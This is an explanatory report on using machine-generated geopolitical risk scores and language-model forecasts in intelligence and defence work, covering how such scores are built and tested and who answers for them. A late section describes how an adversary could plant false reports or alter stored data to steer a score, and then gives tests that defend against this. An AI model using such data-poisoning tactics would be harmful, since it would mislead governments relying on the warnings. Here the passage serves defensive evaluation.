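# Using AI-based geopolitical early warning in intelligence and defence institutions: accountability, human judgement and oversight

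## What a machine-generated risk score is and where it enters intelligence work

Geopolitical early warning means telling a government that a war, a coup or a breakdown of order is becoming more likely in another country, while the government still has time to act. Intelligence and defence agencies have mostly relied on human analysts for this, but some agencies now also use computer models that turn large amounts of data about a country into a risk score. This score is a number that ranks or estimates the chance of a defined event in a defined place and period, such as a 12% chance of a coup in country X within twelve months. The CIA began paying academics to build models of state failure in 1994, long before the current wave of artificial intelligence.

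Warnings written by human analysts are easy to explain, and the chain of accountability behind them is transparent, according to *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. But analysts work more slowly than machines and can read only so much. Whether a government can use a machine-generated risk score to gain speed and still keep that accountability depends on where the score enters the work and what people then do with it.

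### Strategic warning and its neighbours

Strategic warning means telling leaders that a serious threat or change abroad is becoming likely, while they still have time to act. However, Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found little agreement inside the US intelligence community on how to define warning.

Strategic warning is easier to distinguish from tactical warning. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, uses "tactical" only for the search for a specific incident, including who will strike, where, when and by what means. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level of danger and comes well before any sign of a particular attack. Davis compares the official who receives it to a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can still decide how much to spend on locks. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army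 War College article, classifies warnings by how near war is, with strategic warning the earliest and tactical warning in the final days. On either account, a score for a country over the next two years belongs to strategic warning, while a forecast of troop positions next Tuesday is close to tactical.

Detecting a nuclear missile launch is a different activity from scoring geopolitical risk. Satellites and radars detect a launch that has already begun, and commanders have minutes to respond. A risk score concerns something that may never happen, and no sensor can confirm it. *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the Department of Defense directive that organises warning across the US military, covers political and economic instability and state collapse. It lists warning of nuclear missile attack as a separate duty, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency carries out with US Strategic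 Command.

The same directive defines warning as a "communication and acknowledgment" of dangers, so a red square on a dashboard that nobody has opened is not a warning. A warning can also arrive and still fail because the government does not act on it, which a more accurate score would not fix. Davis argues that the public record shows this happening before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when intelligence officers gave strategic warning and officials received and believed it, but the government did not take protective measures to match.

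### How a model produces a score

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre builds the Global Conflict Risk Index for the EU's warning system. The index is a convenient example because its workings are public.

The modellers begin by deciding what counts as the event. In the index described in *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, a country gets the value 1 for any year in which at least one conflict there caused more than 25 battle-related deaths, and 0 otherwise. A bloodless coup therefore counts as 0, and so does a year of severe repression in which few people die in battle. A separate variable counts the deaths, so that the modellers can also estimate how intense a conflict will be. Voutaz calls the definition of "conflict" a fundamental problem, because it changes with the purpose and affects which data the modellers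 select.

They must also choose how far ahead to forecast. *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, a brief from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, explains that the index looks one to four years ahead because the EU wanted to guide slow measures such as education, youth employment and poverty reduction. The brief treats deciding which actions to guide before building the model as a main reason for the system's success, and notes that many organisations hire data teams before they have settled what the forecasts are for.

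The indicators come next. They are measurable facts about each country in each past year. The EU's indicators include the level of democracy and repression, income inequality, infant mortality, corruption, past conflict and conflict in neighbouring countries.

Fitting the model means having a computer find the weights on those indicators that best reproduce what happened in past cases. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the chance *p* of the event is

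p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the indicators and the b's are their weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that b₀ is −4, a war in a neighbouring country adds 0.8, and conflict at home last year adds 3. A peaceful country with peaceful neighbours has a risk of about 2%. A war next door doubles that to about 4%. A country with both a war next door and conflict at home last year has a risk of about 45%. More elaborate machine-learning methods let the indicators combine in ways nobody specified beforehand. This can improve the fit, but it usually makes any single score harder to explain.

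Real models are lopsided in the same way as the invented one. EUISS reports that recent conflict tends to be the strongest predictor of future violence, so countries already at war, such as Yemen, head the EU's list, even though ministers hardly need a model to recognise the risk there.

The output is a number for each country, which the institution usually displays as a ranking or a coloured map. The institution may also set a threshold at which a score triggers an alert that someone has to review. Deciding how readily the system should raise an alert is as much a policy choice as a technical one. The EU's developers, for example, tuned their model to favour false alarms over underestimates. People make all these choices before any analyst sees the score, and the score doesn't show what they chose.

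### Where the score meets the intelligence cycle

*AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating observation and interpretation to a service that can go where they cannot. Textbooks describe this work as a cycle. Leaders state what they need to know (tasking). Agencies collect information and process it into usable form. Analysts judge what it means, the service disseminates the result, and the leaders return with new questions.

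An all-source assessment is a written judgement that analysts form from every kind of available intelligence and open information. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation writes these assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council. It compares analysis to finding and fitting the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment to understanding the picture when some pieces are missing.

A risk score can enter at any of these points. At tasking, a ranking can help agencies decide which countries get attention. During collection, an alert can prompt them to redirect satellites or linguists towards a country that few people were watching. Balakrishnan and colleagues see particular value in this, because it would let agencies keep their people on the highest priorities until something elsewhere looked abnormal. In assessment, analysts weigh the score alongside embassy reporting and intercepted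 messages. At dissemination, it may reach a minister inside the written assessment, or without one if the private office has a login to the dashboard.

The damage a wrong score does depends on the stage at which it is used. At tasking, a score that is too high wastes some weeks of analysts' time. One that is too low is worse and much harder to notice, because nobody opens a file on the country. At dissemination, a score that is too high can lead governments to move diplomats, money or troops.

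### The kinds of tool on offer

Balakrishnan and colleagues reviewed three years of academic and policy literature and, in late 2024, interviewed government users, academics and vendors in Britain and the United States. They sort event-forecasting models into the kinds listed in the first three rows of the table below. The last two rows cover tools of a different design.

| Tool | What it produces | How far ahead | Main weakness |
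|---|---|---|---|
| Instability score | A number per country, often a heat map | Years | May add little to what specialists know |
| Outcome forecast | The likely result of an expected event, such as an election | Weeks to months | Needs rich, labelled data; sensitive to changes in them |
| Location forecast | Where troops, unrest or violence will appear | Days to weeks | Short notice, narrow areas |
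| Language-model forecast | A probability with written reasons | Depends on the question | Reasons may not match how the number arose |
| Scenario tool | Several possible courses of events | Depends on the question | Usually no probability to check |

Instability scores come closest to strategic warning, and some vendors claim to estimate conflict risk two years ahead. Interviewees complained that these scores tell most policymakers what they already know, for example that Denmark is stable and Niger is not. The scores are therefore useful mainly for countries in the middle of the ranking and for detecting changes that desk officers might miss, such as a country climbing thirty places when none of them is watching it.

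Outcome forecasts draw on economic and weather forecasting and work best for events that are already scheduled. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the range of these forecasts as weeks in their text but months in their summary table. Location forecasts use satellite images, social media and news, and analysts have applied them to small areas of intense interest such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

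Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce a risk estimate without anyone first assembling a table of past cases. An analyst types a question in ordinary words, and the system searches recent reporting and returns a probability with a written argument. Analysts can therefore ask one-off questions for which no statistical model exists, such as whether two governments will sign a particular ceasefire by March. However, nobody chose the indicators or can list their weights, rewording the question can change the answer, and the written argument may not accurately reflect how the system computed the probability.

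Scenario tools produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number. After a shock such as the sudden death of a president, an analyst can use them to explore how events might unfold and what each outcome would mean for neighbouring countries and markets. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider this one of the two most promising uses of AI in warning, along with closer tracking of risk indicators, especially for regions that intelligence services usually neglect. They also regard generative AI as less prone than people to cognitive bias. Voutaz disagrees, arguing that models which learn from human writing very probably keep human biases. Voutaz's argument is stronger, because Balakrishnan and colleagues cite research on reducing false output but none showing that the models are less biased than people.

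### Scarce data and unpredictable people

In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. They gave two main reasons.

One difficulty is a shortage of data. Wars and coups have a low base rate, meaning they occur in a small share of the cases watched, so a model has few examples to learn from. Weather forecasters also predict rare events, but they can use their extensive knowledge of ordinary storms to predict a cyclone. Knowledge of ordinary diplomacy doesn't help predict an invasion in the same way. Past researchers gathered conflict data unsystematically and recorded little about what keeps a country stable, and for some regions nobody gathers any data. Balakrishnan and colleagues would like records of tens of thousands of episodes, but report that most existing collections hold dozens or hundreds.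 Useful indicators also differ between countries. The price of subsidised bread matters to stability in Egypt, while oil matters more in Nigeria.

EUISS also notes that the theories behind the EU index come from research on the civil wars that preoccupied Western governments in the 1990s and 2000s. The index is therefore good at anticipating civil wars in poor and unequal countries, but weak at anticipating a great power's decision to invade its neighbour, the event European governments have had most reason to fear since 2022.

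The other reason is that events can depend on what individuals decide. A leader may act on impulse or deceive everyone, including advisers, and even excellent secret intelligence often fails to reveal intentions. People no agency would think to watch can matter as much. A Tunisian fruit seller triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire in December 2010. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that a model can identify a volatile country but will have difficulty predicting when a crisis will begin.

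The interviewees were talking about the systems of 2024, and language models have since become far more capable. That eases part of the data problem, because a system with broad general knowledge can reason about a country from fewer past cases. But more capable models do not increase the number of past coups available for checking their forecasts, and they cannot reveal a decision that a president has not yet made.

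Balakrishnan and colleagues want agencies to treat model outputs as data points for the analyst, not as finished intelligence. They propose that the United States and Britain first repair their data, then run a suite of separate models whose outputs analysts compare with one another and with traditional reporting, and only later attempt a single large simulation of how conflicts start. They write that the models in the second phase need not be accurate, only thought-provoking. That is reasonable for a tool that prompts questions, but not for one whose alerts direct collection or reach a minister. They also hope to free up staff by involving people later in the process. But they insist that people will always have to validate the information and know where it came from, and validation becomes harder the later an analyst gets involved.

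### Why intelligence services have written standards

Any risk score used in an intelligence assessment is subject to existing analytic standards, the written rules that an intelligence community sets for sourcing, objectivity and stating uncertainty. The intelligence failure over Iraq did much to shape the modern standards. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British intelligence judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was, which made the case look stronger than it was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and that nobody had challenged the flawed assessments as they should have.

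Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in 2005, the year after the Butler report. Its holder now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, and PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* requires every member who does all-source work to follow the Common Analytical Standards. The current standards (PHIA, 2025) require assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Under the detailed requirements, analysts must distinguish judgements based on information from those based on assumption, keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, and record how they weighed rival hypotheses. They must also make judgements that events could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability expressed in words and a timeframe.

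A risk score already takes that form, with an event, a number and a period. The way it expresses the number fits less well. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick, which ties set phrases to approximate ranges.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
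| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. That reason does not fully apply to a risk score, which does rest on quantitative data. Converting a score into words can also be difficult, since a model output of 22% falls in a gap between the ranges PHIA assigns to two of its phrases. British analysts must also attach a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, which reflects the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and the volatility of the subject. A score on its own gives a likelihood but no confidence rating. The Common Analytical Standards do not mention machine-generated scores, but they allow each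 organisation to add its own rules.

The American counterpart is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It also requires analysts to be independent of politics, describe the quality of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumption, and set out alternatives. Its scale of probability words differs slightly from the British one, with "likely" extending up to 80% rather than about 75%.

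### Practice by late 2026

The best-documented government system is the EU's, in operation since 2012. Each annual round begins with the index's country ranking. Officials then add qualitative judgements and secret intelligence, including from the EU's Intelligence and Situation Centre, to cover what the statistics miss, such as a newly formed military alliance. Directors in the EU's diplomatic service and the Commission receive a list of 20 countries and choose 10, considering the EU's interests and leverage as well as the risk. The score therefore narrows the list of countries, while the directors make the final choice, which everyone involved understands to be political. The diplomatic service has since added a six-month horizon scan that relies on experts and media monitoring, and has begun work with the Joint Research Centre on a short-term model for regions within countries. EUISS praises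 this work but points out that country teams usually get no extra money and are not bound to act on the recommendations.

Germany's Federal Foreign Office has a comparable data unit, PREVIEW, which uses public data to map and forecast crises for the ministry's diplomats. The American military has used a more tactical tool, Raven Sentry, to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Raven Sentry and a commercial firm's reported prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence of what AI can offer. They took both examples from press accounts, and the press reports successes more readily than false alarms.

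The CIA has said the most about how analysts will use general-purpose AI in their daily work. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis also promised AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms, which would flag trends, help to draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He said that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gives a two-year timetable for the coworkers and says that AI produced the report with no human involvement, which goes further than Defense One's wording. Neither account identifies the report's subject or anyone who checked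 it. Ellis's distinction between helping analysts and thinking for them is also less clear than it sounds, because drafting a key judgement, the part of an assessment that busy readers are most likely to read, involves some of the thinking.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026) said in June that the agency would take "smart risks" with AI, and that only people could decide which path to follow. He also said that acquiring technology used to take the agency up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and that the goal for most acquisitions is now six months. Any testing of a scoring tool before purchase will have to fit within that time.

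## Testing whether a risk score is good enough, and for which use

A company that sells risk scores usually quotes an accuracy figure, for example that its system flagged 80% of new conflicts in advance. To decide whether to rely on the score, an agency also needs to know how often the system raises false alerts, how rare the event is, and what people will do when an alert arrives. A score too weak to justify moving troops may still justify asking a desk officer to read more embassy reporting.

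### What an alert is worth

Suppose an agency watches 200 countries for a year and 2% of them, or four countries, see a new conflict. Its system has a recall of 80%, so it flags 80% of the real events beforehand. Its false-positive rate is 5%, so it also flags 5% of the 196 countries where no conflict begins. With these invented figures, an average year would look like this:

| | New conflict | No new conflict | Total |
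|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3.2 | 9.8 | 13 |
| No alert | 0.8 | 186.2 | 187 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

Only 3.2 of the 13 alerts come before a conflict, so the precision, the share of alerts that the event follows, is about 25%. Three alerts in four are false even though the system wrongly flags only one quiet country in twenty. Quiet countries outnumber the others by 49 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more alerts than a high success rate among the other four. In general,

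precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The alerts are still very informative. The risk in a flagged country is about twelve times the average, while the risk in an unflagged country is 0.8 out of 187, or about 0.4%. Plain accuracy, the share of countries classified correctly, does not reflect this, because it is about 95% for this system and would be about 98% for a system that never raised an alert.

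A seller can also raise precision without improving the model by choosing a more common event. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a new forecasting model, reports that 77 countries, or 40% of the total, had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. At that base rate, the recall and false-positive rate in the example would give a precision of 91%. But the 77 countries include Ukraine and Sudan, where war was already under way and nobody needed an alert. An agency should therefore ask for recall and precision on the event it wants to be warned about.

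### When a 25% risk justifies action

Whether 25% is high enough depends on the measure under consideration. Let C be the cost of the measure, L the loss it would avoid if the conflict came, and p the probability of the conflict. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, which gives the cost-loss rule:

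act when p > C / L

If updating an evacuation plan and sending two more diplomats costs €1 million and would avoid a €20 million loss, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/20, or 5%. A flagged country at 25% is well above it. If stationing an evacuation force nearby costs €10 million and would avoid the same loss, the threshold is 50%, so the same alert does not justify it. In an unflagged country, at 0.4%, neither measure is worth its cost. Governments can therefore sensibly arrange their responses in steps, taking cheap measures at low probabilities and expensive ones only at higher probabilities.

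*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) puts its forecasts into a framework of this kind, in which a decision-maker chooses the number of interventions that minimises the combined cost of conflict and intervention. In practice, L is the hardest number to find, because it is the loss that the measure would avoid, which is much less than the cost of the war if the measure often fails. If mediation has a one in five chance of preventing a war, L is a fifth of the war's cost, and the threshold is five times as high as for a measure that always worked.

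Published estimates of the value of prevention need care for the same reason. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports that a study cited at a European Commission workshop in March 2025, and conducted with the International Monetary Fund, estimated that $1 spent on prevention could save up to $103. If an agency used that figure as the ratio of L to C, the threshold would fall to about 1% and every alert in the example would justify spending. But $103 is the saving in the most favourable case, and an agency needs an estimate for the specific measure and type of country it is considering.

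### Checking the probabilities

The cost-loss rule only works if the stated probability is about right. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, testers collect all the forecasts of around 20%, for example, and count how often the event followed. This takes many forecasts. If 13 countries each had a true risk of 25%, between one and six of them would have a conflict in about 95% of years, so testers can detect only large errors from one year's results.

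Good calibration isn't sufficient either. A forecaster who gave every country a 2% risk every year would be perfectly calibrated in the example and no help to anyone. Testers therefore also use the Brier score, which rewards forecasters both for calibration and for telling risky countries from safe ones:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Three ways of forecasting the 200 countries in the example would score as follows:

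| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2% for every country | 0.0196 |
| 25% for flagged countries, 0.4% for the rest | 0.0160 |
| 80% for flagged countries, 0.4% for the rest | 0.0360 |

The last two forecasts flag the same 13 countries. The third does worse than a forecast that gives every country the average risk, because it overstates the risk in the flagged countries. A reader who hears that a system "catches 80% of conflicts" and assumes each alert means an 80% risk overstates the risk in the same way.

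All three scores look close to perfect because the event is rare and most forecasts are easy. Testers therefore report skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to that of a simple reference forecast. With the 2% forecast as the reference, the well-calibrated system has a skill of 18%. Testers also can't compare Brier scores from different sets of questions, since the questions may differ in difficulty.

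A skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, can mislead if the reference is very cautious. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares two conflict models with a forecast of no change. It finds that both models clearly beat that forecast on every measure except the Brier score, where the no-change forecast stays competitive because it is so conservative. An agency that wants a ranked list of countries should also measure how many of the actual events happened in countries near the top of the list.

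### A test that resembles real use

Developers can make almost any model fit the past. The basic safeguard is out-of-time testing, in which they fit the model on data up to some date and score its forecasts only for later periods. If they divide the cases at random instead, the model may learn from a country's war in 2019 and then be scored on forecasting the tension of 2018. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), a test of language models on the escalation of armed conflict, includes 310 later cases from five countries and, as a further safeguard, 300 cases from 12 countries that played no part in development. The researchers changed nothing in the system after seeing those results. Agencies should also test on unseen countries in this way if they want a score to cover places that analysts rarely watch.

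The score should also have to beat a forecast that next year will be like this year, which takes no effort to produce. Conflict tends to persist, so this baseline is hard to beat. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier contest run by VIEWS, an academic forecasting project, a model that always predicted no change in the number of deaths beat most of the entries on common measures. Even the most sophisticated entries tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

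Mueller and Rauh call forecasting those outbreaks the hard problem. A model can score well overall by listing the countries already at war, but such a list doesn't help where prevention would be most useful. Testers should therefore publish separate results for new and continuing conflicts, and compare each with the baseline. The no-change baseline has a recall of zero for new conflicts, so a comparison with specialists' lists of quiet countries that worry them is more demanding.

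Sudden changes in a conflict can cause both missed events and false alarms. In *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), the spread of fighting in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan added to the missed events, while a decline in fighting in north-eastern Nigeria added to the false alarms. The paper argues that some of these false alarms identified real danger, because Boko Haram's retreat in 2015 was a short-term trend and the long-term risk remained. That is a fair point about Nigeria, but a developer could use the same argument to excuse any false alarm. The agency should decide before the test which near misses, if any, it will count as successes.

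### How accurate the conflict models are

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, forecasts monthly deaths from armed conflict. Its researchers, mainly at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), have also organised a public test of such forecasts. In the 2023/24 challenge, teams had to forecast monthly deaths in each country from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024, and could also forecast deaths in squares of land about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. PRIO counted 23 models from 13 teams and set up a public dashboard to score them each month as the death counts arrived. Teams also made retrospective forecasts for 2018 to 2023, because a single year provides little evidence.

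Hegre and colleagues asked for a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, because an average can hide the danger. An expected toll of about one death could mean one almost certain death or a 1% chance of a massacre of a hundred people. Averages are poor guides here because no deaths occurred in 87% of country-months, or in 99% of the monthly records for the smaller squares.

*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* found that the 2020 version of VIEWS beat simple persistence. But the paper's own model, HydraNet, used only where and when past violence occurred and still ranked cases better than VIEWS on all three types of violence tested. Economic and political indicators may therefore add less to short-range forecasts than their prominence in country-risk products implies. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) illustrates a different weakness in VIEWS. Along the border between Kenya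 and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. The rival model that the paper promotes predicted eight such squares. One border over six months, chosen by a competitor, doesn't establish a general error rate, but the pattern is plausible because the VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence.

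ConflictForecast addresses the hard problem more directly. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes how the system sorts more than 5 million news articles into 15 topics and combines each country's mix of topics with its history of violence. Every month it publishes the risk of violence over the next three and twelve months for more than 170 countries. The developers report that news text adds significant predictive power for countries without recent violence. They also report that the version that includes a country's history is better informed but reacts less to changes in the news than the version that uses only news. An agency may therefore want the first for ranking countries and the second for noticing change. The developers exclude invasions of one country by another, so neither version forecasts them.

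Participants at the Commission's workshop heard much the same about the field as a whole, that models work best in regions that are already unstable and struggle to predict new conflicts in peaceful societies. *The Raleigh Report* (2025), published by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, goes further. It argues that researchers should stop pretending to predict conflict accurately a year or more ahead and concentrate on monitoring and short-term warning. ACLED runs its own short-term alert system, so it has an interest in that argument. Still, anyone selling a two-year risk score should have to show how well it predicts two years ahead, even if it has good results at one month.

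### Language models against expert forecasters

The evidence on language models has changed much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems for the probabilities of events that have not yet happened. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, this removes any risk that a model learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases that include ACLED's records of violence. ForecastBench compares the AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions.

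In October 2025 the superforecasters still led by a modest margin, and the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the top AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

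Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison is between improving machines and human results that have not been updated since. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in this objection, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), writing on a forecasting forum, points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on its market questions, which is already a good forecast. By August 2026, 442 of the forecasters had done worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number tested. An agency's test can have the same weakness if the system reads analysts' reports before producing its score, so testers should check whether the score is any better than the reports.

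Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. In its spring 2026 tournament, it compared teams of ten on 99 questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series. A negative score means the professionals did better.

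| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026, four individual professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. This matters for Balakrishnan and colleagues' proposal that agencies run several models side by side, because combining a few good models can help, but adding weak ones makes the result worse.

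De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks language models are now close to matching the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers the comparison on standard forecasting questions largely settled in AI's favour and asks how well the skill carries over to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. Governments constantly ask conditional questions, such as whether suspending aid would make a coup more likely, but they can check the forecast only for the condition that occurs.

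These results make part of the April 2025 conclusion, that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, out of date. Professional forecasters were then beating the bots by the widest margins in the Metaculus series, and about a year later the gap had almost vanished. An agency can no longer assume that its analysts will forecast better than a good AI system. But the conclusion was about flashpoints, which human experts often miss, so matching those experts doesn't make an AI system reliable at predicting them. The spring tournament covered subjects from cryptocurrency to sport, and its typical questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ninety-nine such questions can't show how well anyone forecasts a war in a previously quiet country, so the April 2025 conclusion still stands for those cases.

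### How a good test result can mislead

The most common fault in a back-test, a trial on past events, is leakage, where the system has information nobody had at the time. A language model trained in 2026 was trained on text about the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so its "forecast" of that war may just reproduce what that text reported. A search tool can also bring in articles written after the event. Leakage can affect statistical models too, because researchers correct conflict data for months afterwards. In the VIEWS challenge, teams had final death counts for the retrospective tests but only provisional counts for early 2024. Mueller and colleagues limit the problem with rolling forecasts, which give the model at each date only the information a decision-maker could have had. The safest test for a language model uses events that have not happened yet.

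Even a score that passed a sound test can become unreliable through drift, when the world, the data or the model changes and the old results no longer apply. BBC Monitoring, a service that follows foreign media, supplies about 70% of the articles listed for ConflictForecast, so a change in its coverage could move a country's score even if nothing in the country had changed. Participants at the Commission's workshop also worried about funding cuts at important data sources. A supplier may also replace the language model inside a product without changing the product's name. Agencies can guard against drift by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every change and comparing the new scores with the old.

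Thin news coverage causes errors that do not show up in an overall accuracy figure. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, divided the number of English-language articles about each of 22 countries by the number of conflict events there. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. Nemkova then asked two language models, given only the country and the period, whether deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level. On 660 test cases, Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the 120 cases from the most-covered countries and missed all five escalations that occurred.

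A simple regression on recent violence, without the country's name as an input, scored 0.402 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Llama scored 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333, the same as predicting escalation every time. Giving the models recent event counts made their overall results worse. Both models date from 2024 and had no search tools, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems that now match superforecasters. The test design is still useful because it shows whether a system's forecasts track events or only reflect the country's reputation. ACLED, the source of the outcome data, misses more events where there are few journalists, so a test in those places can count a correct warning as a false alarm.

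An adversary may also corrupt the data deliberately. A government planning an attack could plant calming reports in local media, or flood the news with alarming stories about a different country. It could also break into the system and alter the stored data. In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of a system they use to analyse open-source (public and commercial) material, such as news and satellite images. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source who said that the hack did not involve classified networks, and who described a disruption and limited exposure of information. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the disruption was over.

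The breach shows that outsiders can get into the kind of system that would feed a risk score, though neither account reports that anyone altered data. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an intruder who sees what analysts search for learns their priorities and blind spots. Such an intruder could also better judge where false reports would do the most damage. Bernstein added that these systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet.

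Agencies can test for both kinds of corruption before they rely on a score. They can remove one source at a time and see whether a country's score falls sharply, which would show that a single compromised outlet could control it. They can add invented reports to a copy of the data and measure how many it takes to trigger or suppress an alert. They can also regularly compare the stored data with the suppliers' originals, running the comparison on a separate network that an intruder in the main system could not reach.

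### Running in

Before relying on a score, an agency should run the system on live data for a period in which staff record every score but nobody uses one. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), an entry in the VIEWS challenge, describes a procedure that agencies could follow. Teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024, and the organisers stored them securely until the outcomes were known. This rules out leakage, because the outcomes do not yet exist when the forecasts are made.

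Keeping the scores out of use during a running-in period also makes their accuracy easier to measure. Once the system is in use, a government may act on a correct warning and prevent the conflict, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. An agency that judges the system after years of use has to account for such effects. During the running-in period, analysts should record their own probabilities for the same events without seeing the scores. Otherwise the agency can't tell whether the system adds anything to what its analysts already know.

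The agency should write down the events, the baseline, the measures and the pass mark before the test period starts. Similarly, Hegre and colleagues published the rules and entries for their challenge before the outcomes were known. The agency also needs a rule for when a sealed score suddenly jumps. It could reasonably let a single official outside the analytic team see extreme scores and unseal them in an emergency, recording the reason and excluding that country from the test.

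A year is too short to prove that a system is accurate. If four new conflicts start each year, a system whose true recall is only 50% will still flag at least three of them in 31% of years. Over three years and twelve conflicts, its chance of flagging at least nine falls to 7%. The CIA wants to complete most acquisitions within six months, which is too soon for any twelve-month forecast to reach its end date. The agency can use those months to score one- and three-month forecasts, try to corrupt the data and rerun past cases under strict time limits. It can then buy the system on a contract that lets it withdraw, and keep the twelve-month scores sealed for longer.

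The agency should then approve the score for a particular use. If flagged countries turn out to face about a 25% risk, the agency can use alerts to prompt a review by a desk officer, which even a 5% risk might justify. It should not send the same alerts straight to a minister as grounds for a measure that requires at least a 50% risk.

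## Deciding who answers for the score, the judgement and the decision

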